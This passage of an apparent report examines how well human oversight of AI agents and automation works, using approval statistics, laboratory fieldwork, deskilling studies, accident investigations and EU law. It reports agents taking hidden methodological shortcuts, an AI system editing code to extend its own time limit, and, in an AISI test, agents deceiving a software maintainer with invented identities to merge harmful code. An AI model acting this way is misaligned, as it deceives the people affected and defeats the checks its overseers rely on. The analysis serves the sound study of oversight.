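Another weakness of the 97% figure is that it covers only the commands the software asked about. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules, such as permission to run any Python code, had much the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Users in those sessions would make hardly any approval decisions, so the approval logs would contain no bad ones.

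It is hard to say which way this distorts the 97%. Users who have exempted routine commands see prompts only for less routine ones, and approving nearly all of those is more worrying. But users who switch the prompts off drop out of the figure, so those who remain may be more careful.

Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article about the launch of the automated alternative to these prompts, gives an approval rate of 93%. If Anthropic measured both figures the same way, the share of prompts that users rejected more than halved, from 7% to 3%, by August 2026. This could be because the agent proposed safer commands, users grew wearier, or the people still seeing prompts changed, and the two percentages are consistent with all three.

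An earlier Anthropic study covered millions of interactions. According to Resilient Cyber, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says they don't intervene much more often. Experienced users may have sensibly moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. The increase in automatic approval could also reflect who keeps using the agent, because people who dislike delegating are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

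None of these figures measures how often something went wrong. The closest Anthropic comes is an analysis of sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded each session for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live database appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which people approved commands manually, and in 2.4% of those in which an automated check approved them.

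This suggests that human approval let through more serious harm, but the comparison was not controlled. Users chose the mode and may have given the agent different kinds of work in each. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure how common such harm is overall. Anthropic published them to justify making the automated check the default.

### Fieldwork in a biology laboratory

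Someone who approves a sensible plan still has to check whether the agent followed it. Passi and Singh studied this problem by observing a computational biology laboratory where scientists test agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks. They distinguish three oversight practices, which are auditing (reconstructing what an agent did after it has finished), monitoring (following the agent while it works) and steering (setting its instructions and limits beforehand).

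In one task, an agent had to use videos of fruit flies to calculate each fly's average speed with a small light on and with it off, then average the results across all the flies. Its final figures were within the team's tolerance, so it would have passed. But when the team audited the run, they found that the agent had used a single fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

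A log of approvals and overrides would have recorded this as a correct output that was correctly approved. The scientists found the fault only because they examined the procedure, and they were unusually well placed to do that because their project was to test agents. Someone who had delegated the analysis to save time would have had less reason to check the procedure.

The example of monitoring involves a quicker check. In another task, the agent had to classify whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging through the air. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the two front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in opposition, something has gone wrong. The check doesn't require reading any code, but the person has to know how flies walk.

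It also misses some errors. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting shifts every label by one video frame. The plot still looks plausible, but the labels no longer match the movement. Passi and Singh say the laboratory had no system for watching agents continuously. The team ran the agents and examined the results afterwards, so the case shows more about what a useful monitoring signal might look like than about how well people monitor a live agent.

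People on the project disagreed about how much to tell the agent when steering it. A short prompt gave it the goal and the data, and a long one added intermediate steps and helper functions. The project's supervisor worried that a long prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent would get credit for the scientists' work. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run. Ordinary users face a trade-off too, because writing instructions to prevent mistakes is part of the work they hoped to hand over.

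Steering can also fail because the agent gets around the limits. Passi and Singh describe a 2024 test of The AI Scientist, a system the company Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

From this work, Passi and Singh derive four components of effective oversight: knowledge of what the system can do, observation of what it is doing, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, but they find that developers concentrate on it, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. An agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for that account because it may be incomplete or wrong.

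Knowledge and observation correspond roughly to what this report calls epistemic access, and control and intervention to causal power. Self-control and fitting intentions have no counterpart among the four components, although the advice to employers does include giving overseers enough time and authority. Their absence may reflect the setting, since the scientists were interested in finding faults and were not paid by the number of outputs they approved.

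These cases show that a correct output can hide a faulty procedure, and that finding the fault may take someone who could have done the analysis without help. A few cases from one laboratory cannot show how often agents take such shortcuts or how often people miss them.

### How overseers lose skill

Bainbridge argued in 1983, with examples from industrial plants and aircraft, that automation can make operators worse at the work. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires practised skill, which fades when the operator no longer uses it. Operators also usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than before at a time when they are out of practice.

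Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people recall best what they use often. An operator also needs an up-to-date sense of what the process is doing. Before automation, operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a machine doesn't get that time.

Bainbridge also argued that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person cannot check those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. (The earlier discussion of checkable evidence gives some exceptions.) Another worry was that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that their successors would never have that skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or practice on a simulator.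 Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they would get the least practice on the job.

Evidence that AI has this effect on experienced professionals is recent and thin. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence among clinicians. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres that introduced a polyp-detecting AI in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers could therefore compare how 19 experienced doctors performed without AI before it was introduced and afterwards, when they used it on other days.

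They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. This differs from the detection rate defined earlier, because nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas. Over about three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Over about three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

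Loss of skill is one explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI may become less motivated and focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when an AI helped them look for polyps. But Budzyń's study only compared two periods, and other things changed between them.

The most obvious alternative explanation is that the mix of patients changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists instead. The total number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. If the additional patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors were as good as ever. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of patients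 were examined. The doctors may also have been hurrying, which the researchers could not check because they had no data on how long each inspection took.

The results with the AI switched on add to the doubt. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, more than without it but less than before it was introduced. One would expect this if the later patients had fewer adenomas. The doctors could also have lost more skill than the AI could make up for, but that seems a lot to lose in three months after an average career of nearly 28 years. After adjustment, the difference between examinations with AI and those from before its introduction was not statistically significant.

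The decline was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, and the men's decline could easily be due to chance. Nothing about the AI obviously explains the difference between the women and the men. The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that unusually good results may simply have returned to normal.

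The Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues measured the share of 5,013 examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement while using the AI was statistically significant. But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish decline. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and nearly two years of ordinary learning could have hidden any loss among them.

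The two studies may also both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect could be temporary. The experienced Norwegians had also gained nothing from the AI, and if they largely ignored it, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, argue that doctors who practise one task less may be giving more attention to others. They consider this harmless unless the AI is missing, degraded or misleading. For an overseer, those are the occasions that matter most. They recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work with the AI switched off. In their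 reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, the Polish researchers describe their own study as a source of hypotheses and call for proper trials.

Both colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors find growths without help, a skill they would need to notice a growth the AI had missed. Neither study counted how many of the AI's misses the doctors caught while using it, so neither measured oversight directly.

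### Do agents wear down their own overseers?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and strengthen it. They argue that the way companies now build and deploy agents damages the abilities that oversight requires, or, in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper presents no new data, and it is not fully independent of the laboratory fieldwork, which one of its three authors, Samir Passi, also conducted.

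Their argument starts from the fact that the user of an agent is usually also its overseer. Users have to judge a fast stream of plans, commands and messages while doing their own work, and they take shortcuts because they cannot examine it all. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Neither shortcut would have caught the fruit fly agent. As the agent takes over more of the work, users get less practice at the analysis that would expose an error, so they rely on shortcuts even more.

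The slogan overstates the loss of skill. According to the paper, people lose skill by leaving the work to the machine, and someone who checks an agent's work thoroughly still gets some practice. An overseer who spent two days a week doing the same work by hand might lose very little. The paper's remedies depend on overseers being able to keep their skills, since they include regular work without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks, and giving oversight to someone who does not benefit from approving the output.

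Critics could reply that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user has to follow as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. These are good reasons to think overseeing agents is harder, but they don't show that people fail to learn it. The Claude Code figures don't settle the question either, because they don't include what experienced users missed.

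Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the argument that better tools will solve the problem, but point out that people need critical judgement to use an explanation well, and that no interface can prevent fatigue in a long session. The plot of the flies' legs, for example, made checking much easier, but only for someone who already knew what a walking fly should look like.

The strongest challenge comes from automating the oversight itself. Anthropic accepts much of the diagnosis, since it also found that people stop paying attention to repeated prompts, but it responded by automating most of these decisions. In its test with planted dangerous commands, the automated check blocked 89%, while human testers blocked 13.6%. Breaks and rotation would have to raise the human rate more than sixfold to match the automated check, and Mitchell and colleagues offer no evidence that they would.

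The comparison is less favourable to automation when the decision depends on what the user wants. A classifier can recognise a command that deletes a database, but it is less able to tell that a plan would build the wrong thing, and users reject plans most often. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If the automated check handles everything else, those people, much like Bainbridge's plant operators, will face the most dangerous commands with very little practice on ordinary ones.

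## What accident and incident investigations show

A log may record that an overseer approved an output after forty seconds. An accident investigator can often find out what the overseer was looking at in that time, what the machine was doing and what the employer already knew. Organisations seldom examine their overseers this closely until something has gone wrong.

The four investigations discussed here vary in quality. Independent agencies published full reports on a fatal test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona, and on two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The UK AI Security Institute investigated its own test of AI agents. The US military has not published its findings on a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

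### The test car in Tempe

In March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself through Tempe at night when it hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from sensor data and footage from a camera facing the employee.

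The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to then delay hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and to leave the operator to respond. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software would not brake fully just to reduce the impact.

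The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down toward the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond.

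The operator therefore had causal power, since the brake and steering wheel worked and she had time to use them. She was not paying attention, so she lacked both self-control, in the sense used here, and epistemic access. Her intentions are also open to question, since she chose to watch a show. This was a human failure by the rough test given at the start.

Yet the same operator had responded well 19 minutes earlier, taking control three seconds after the car alerted her that its driving system was disengaging. Avoiding the pedestrian was harder because she had to notice a failure that the software itself had not recognised. By the time the software recognised it, even an attentive operator could have done little with the warning.

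Uber knew that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 who had broken its phone ban, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. In the autumn of 2017, it cut the number of people in each car from two to one. A new tablet had made it easier to record unusual events, and using one operator per car let the company run more cars. The second person had helped watch the road and, by being there, had reminded the driver to watch it too.

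A routine check of the cabin video would probably have exposed the problem. The operator looked down 23 times in just the last three minutes before the crash. But supervisors rarely watched the videos unless someone had reported a possible violation, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

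The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the car. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

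The car's own emergency braking might have been a better backup than either person. The car was a Volvo, and Uber had switched off Volvo's braking system during autonomous driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so those results are probably optimistic, but the NTSB cites a track test in which the same car model avoided a dummy or slowed down a great deal.

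### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The flight software involved was conventional automation that followed fixed rules, not AI, but the crashes are the clearest case here of missing causal power. The pilots were alert, trained and trying to save their own lives, and the software repeatedly counteracted what they did.

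The software was called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the aircraft's nose seemed too high, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings on both flights. Pilots could move the stabiliser back with switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they stopped. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also interrupted automatic nose-down movements of the stabiliser, but Boeing disabled that override for MCAS.

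According to the 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, the automated system MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept countering it, then handed control to the first officer, who corrected it less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the sea. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew did not know what was pushing the nose down.

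On Flight 610, lack of knowledge may have mattered more than lack of power to intervene. A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They landed safely after disconnecting the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches, which the pilots of Flight 610 also had.

The Ethiopian crash is a stronger example of missing causal power. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing had referred pilots to an existing procedure that included the cutout switches, and the Ethiopian crew used them to cut power to the stabiliser motor. They could then move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand, and at their speed the force of the air on the tail made it too hard to turn. The wheel was what Sterz and colleagues would call a pseudo-option, at least at that speed. The crew switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes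 after take-off.

Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed to the crash. Commenting on Ethiopia's 2022 final report, the NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by managing the event properly, and that the report paid too little attention to their performance. For example, they had left the engines at take-off power, and the resulting speed made the trim wheel harder to turn. The criticism is fair, but an override gives the crew much less power if it works only when they do several things correctly within a few minutes, with alarms sounding.

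Boeing had evidence of the danger years before the crashes. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing still assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. After the Lion Air accident and before the second crash, the aviation regulator estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nothing changed, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

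A more realistic simulation would have exposed the faulty assumption. In a separate 2019 review of the MAX, the NTSB found that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to MCAS moving the stabiliser, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could trigger it. On the accident flights, the failed sensor also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the crews had to diagnose several problems at once instead of the one the test pilots had faced.

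### The AI Security Institute's agents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026, it set agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with 122 runs across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how some of the agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations.

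AISI wanted to measure the most that the models could do, so it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going out of bounds, but agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

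AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

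Two groups of people were overseeing the agents, though only one had been assigned to. AISI's staff had ample causal power, since they stopped every run within about an hour of noticing the problem. But they lacked epistemic access. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the agents as they worked. The behaviour began on 25 July, and staff discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system.

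The maintainer seems to have met all four conditions. The code could not be merged without approval, the text of the change was there to inspect, and nothing forced a quick decision. A member of the public also opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment, and somebody warned publicly that it was malicious. The agent denied this and added a false endorsement from another of its invented identities. The persuasion experiments described earlier give reason to worry about such pressure, but their participants mostly had no conclusive evidence to check, whereas here the harmful code was visible to anyone who could read it.

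AISI already knew that open internet access carried a risk, but had judged it acceptable with earlier models. By its own account, it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. All its other evaluations already used finer network controls. Those controls might have prevented the incident, and live monitoring could have revealed it sooner.

AISI credits human judgement and good security practice with stopping the worst outcomes, but warns that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". It is now building tighter network controls and monitoring that can block actions as they happen. This seems right, because a maintainer who refused once might be tired or busy next time, and a more capable agent might write harmful code that looks harmless.

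The software developer Simon Willison (2026) argues in *Incident Report* that attacks on real targets were to be expected once AISI had combined internet access with disabled filters. AISI agrees that its choices partly enabled the behaviour, but says it did not foresee behaviour this severe. It is also unsure how far the agents understood that their targets were real. Their understanding matters more for judging what the models would do elsewhere than for judging oversight, since the maintainer had to catch the code whatever the agent believed.

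### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts differ. Just Security describes strong evidence that the weapon was an American Tomahawk missile, and says several news outlets have reported that a preliminary US military inquiry found American forces probably responsible.

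The United States has still not published an account of why it happened. Egypt Independent reports that investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April, and that officials then wanted to look further into failures that went back years. In July, Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. The Pentagon had still not released any by 26 November, according to O'Connor. Nearly everything known about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials and journalists' reconstructions.

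Just Security says the preliminary inquiry into the Iran school strike blamed outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The United States had once classed the building as part of an Iranian naval facility. The Decoder, relaying a *Los Angeles Times* report, says an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because military systems did not share information. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that public information showed a school there, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. A reviewer who saw only the old record would have had little reason to doubt it.

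Another account gives AI a larger role. American forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combined satellite images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, and proposed which unit should strike a target and how. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike That Killed 123 Iranian Schoolchildren* (2026), the unreleased Pentagon review cites reliance on Maven, outdated intelligence and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target.

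Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Officials who spoke to The New York Times in March 2026 also thought new technology was an unlikely cause, and blamed a common kind of human error. The role of Anthropic's Claude, a language model that worked with Maven, is disputed. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times says it does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

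These accounts are compatible. If a database wrongly listed the school as a military building, software that drew on it could have passed the error to a commander faster, with less chance for anyone to question it. The software would then have worked as designed, consistent with Palantir's denial, and the military could still have relied on it too much.

The main public official findings come from a United Nations fact-finding mission. Jeyaretnam (2026), in *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says*, reports that the mission concluded the United States launched indiscriminate attacks that killed civilians, including the one on the school. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writing for the anti-war site Antiwar.com, says the mission rejected the possibility of an accidental hit during an attack on the neighbouring base and concluded that the United States had intentionally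 targeted the building. This finding does not settle what part AI played, and it is compatible with outdated intelligence, since the attackers could have aimed at the building without knowing it was a school.

Nobody has established publicly who reviewed this target, what was on their screen or how long they took. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Reviews could have taken much longer than that, because fifty teams working in parallel could have spent 72 minutes on each target, and planners may have approved some targets long before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review such targets. His informed opinion is about the war in general and doesn't establish how this target was reviewed.

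The most likely failure, then, is a lack of epistemic access. Whoever approved the strike presumably had the power to refuse it, but may not have known of any reason to. Haste could also have weakened self-control. The analyst who flagged the site in 2019 knew that something had changed. A new comparison of satellite images would probably have revealed the change, as would a rule against striking targets that nobody had rechecked for years. Semafor reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested such a comparison.

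### The moral crumple zone

Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab, according to EconoTimes. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that oversight was effective. If that person saw only a false record, they would have had no way to know that the decision was wrong.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people in this position can become a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human absorbs the blame for a system over which they had limited control, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

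The 737 MAX pilots fit this description well. They did not make the decisions to have the MCAS software rely on a single sensor and to leave it out of the manual. But Boeing had assumed that crews would recover the aircraft from a software fault, so when they did not, it was easy to blame the crashes on a failure to follow procedure and overlook those decisions.

The Tempe operator is a less clear example, because she could have prevented the crash by watching the road. But she also bore the criminal consequences. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. (The next section covers legal responsibility.) The NTSB is barred from assigning blame, which may be why its report could treat her as both negligent and badly supervised. If a company puts operators alone in cars that mostly drive themselves and rarely checks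 on them, it should expect some operators to stop watching the road.

Blame can also shift from people to the machine. If an army says that an AI chose the wrong target, the people who failed to update the database, or who cut the staff assigned to prevent civilian harm, may escape attention. O'Connor recalls that no AI was involved when an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and that investigators blamed error by an overwhelmed crew. Asking whether the human or the machine was at fault can distract from who set up the work and what information they supplied.

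### What a causal sequence leaves out

Investigations are good at establishing a sequence of causes when the evidence survives. The Tempe operator told the NTSB that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no interaction, and the streaming service's records showed a programme playing on her phone. Interviews alone would have suggested that the tablet had distracted her, and would probably have led to a different remedy. The causes of the Minab incident remain in dispute mainly because of the lack of published records.

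Investigations are much worse at showing how often oversight fails. Uber had records of 18 phone violations, but it kept records only of the video checks that found a violation. If managers had checked 20 operators, nearly all of them were breaking the rule, but if they had checked 2,000 videos, each from a different trip, they found one violation in about 110 trips. The NTSB could show that the company knew about the risk, but not how large it was.

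Accident reports also do not show how often oversight succeeds, because successes rarely lead to an investigation. The Lion Air crew who saved their aircraft the day before it crashed are a rare exception, and investigators studied their flight only because of the crash. The crew's written report mentioned faulty airspeed and altitude readings but left out the shaking control column and their use of the cutout switches, so the next pilots did not learn about the one action that had worked.

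AISI did better in one respect, because it reviewed all 122 runs, not just the one that set off the alarm. Even so, 10 in 122 is a poor estimate of how often agents misbehave, because the runs were not independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and reused. The maintainer's refusal is also only a single result, and a maintainer who caught only half of such attempts would still have had an even chance of catching this one.

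The 2019 note about Minab looks like a more obvious warning in hindsight than it may have at the time. Nobody has said how many similar notes analysts wrote about other sites, or how many of them turned out to matter. A reviewer who stopped a strike for every such note might save a school but also block many lawful strikes. To judge that trade-off, a military would have to review ordinary strikes as well as notorious ones. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, because then nobody can tell whether an AI tool is making things better or worse.

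## What laws, courts and regulators accept as proof of human involvement

An organisation that claims to have human oversight may have to prove it to a regulator, a court or the person its decision affects. Under the EU's AI Act, the main issue is whether the system allows people to oversee it, while under data protection law it is whether a person really took part in the decision. Neither law sets a minimum detection rate for overseers.

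### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Most of its duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system, rather than the deployer, the organisation that uses it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reproduces Article 14 in full.

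Paragraph 1 requires providers to design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from intended use or foreseeable misuse. This applies especially to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality.

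Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them in, specify them for the deployer to put in place, or do both. For example, a company selling software that ranks job applicants might include a control that lets employers override the ranking, and tell them to have someone read a sample of the rejected applications.

Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

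- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much (automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure

Understanding the system and interpreting its output are forms of epistemic access, and the ability to override or stop the system is causal power. The list covers self-control only in its point about automation bias, and it does not cover fitting intentions. An overseer could have every ability on the list and still oversee the system poorly because they have 600 cases a day and a bonus for clearing them. Article 26 partly fills the gap by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to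 support them.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The second check adds little if both people tend to miss the same false matches.

EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These are probably among the main uses of the systems the rule covers, and ones where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation.

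An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. So no authority has yet had to decide whether a company's oversight satisfies Article 14.

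### Enabling oversight and proving that it worked

An overseer can have every ability in Article 14 and still miss most errors. The breast-screening readers described at the start were free to ignore the AI tool, yet they caught far fewer of the cancers it missed than they did when reading alone. A provider could reasonably say that its tool enabled those readers to oversee it, but someone had to count the cancers they caught to find out whether their oversight worked.

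The clause on automation bias has the same gap. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, but not that they avoid it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the Act should regulate the risk of bias directly instead of requiring awareness. They also argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how a system's design and context of use cause bias.

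The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports their doubts, since a clear warning did not stop recruiters and bankers from following the biased AI.

It is hard to prove even that an overseer is aware of automation bias or of a system's limitations. Langer and colleagues point out that there is no clear standard for when an overseer has recognised the bias or understands the limitations well enough. A training certificate is easy to produce, but it shows only that the overseer completed a course.

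For most of the uses the Act lists, providers assess their own systems and keep technical documentation for the authorities to inspect. Much will therefore depend on technical standards. A provider that follows an official European standard written for the Act benefits from a presumption that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. If that standard asks for a document describing the oversight measures, the document may be enough. If it asks for a test of overseers, the provider will need results. (The next section compares checklists with such tests.)

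In 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still working on a "trustworthiness framework" for AI, and the international standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, was still a committee draft. The European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI partly because the European standards were late. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias, which would at least give an auditor something more specific to check than awareness of that bias.

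Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any oversight arrangement could count as compliant. The risk is greatest when an auditor accepts a justification written after the fact, because a company can then defend nearly any form of oversight as the best available.

### When a decision counts as automated

Courts and regulators have more experience of judging human involvement under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. VinciWorks, a compliance training company, explains that such decisions are allowed if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Where safeguards apply, they include the ability to obtain human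 intervention, express a view and challenge the decision.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company does not have to offer those safeguards if a person takes part in the decision. Companies therefore have a reason to put someone at the end of an automated process even if that person does nothing useful. The usual answer is to require that the involvement be meaningful. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must base their intervention on all relevant data.

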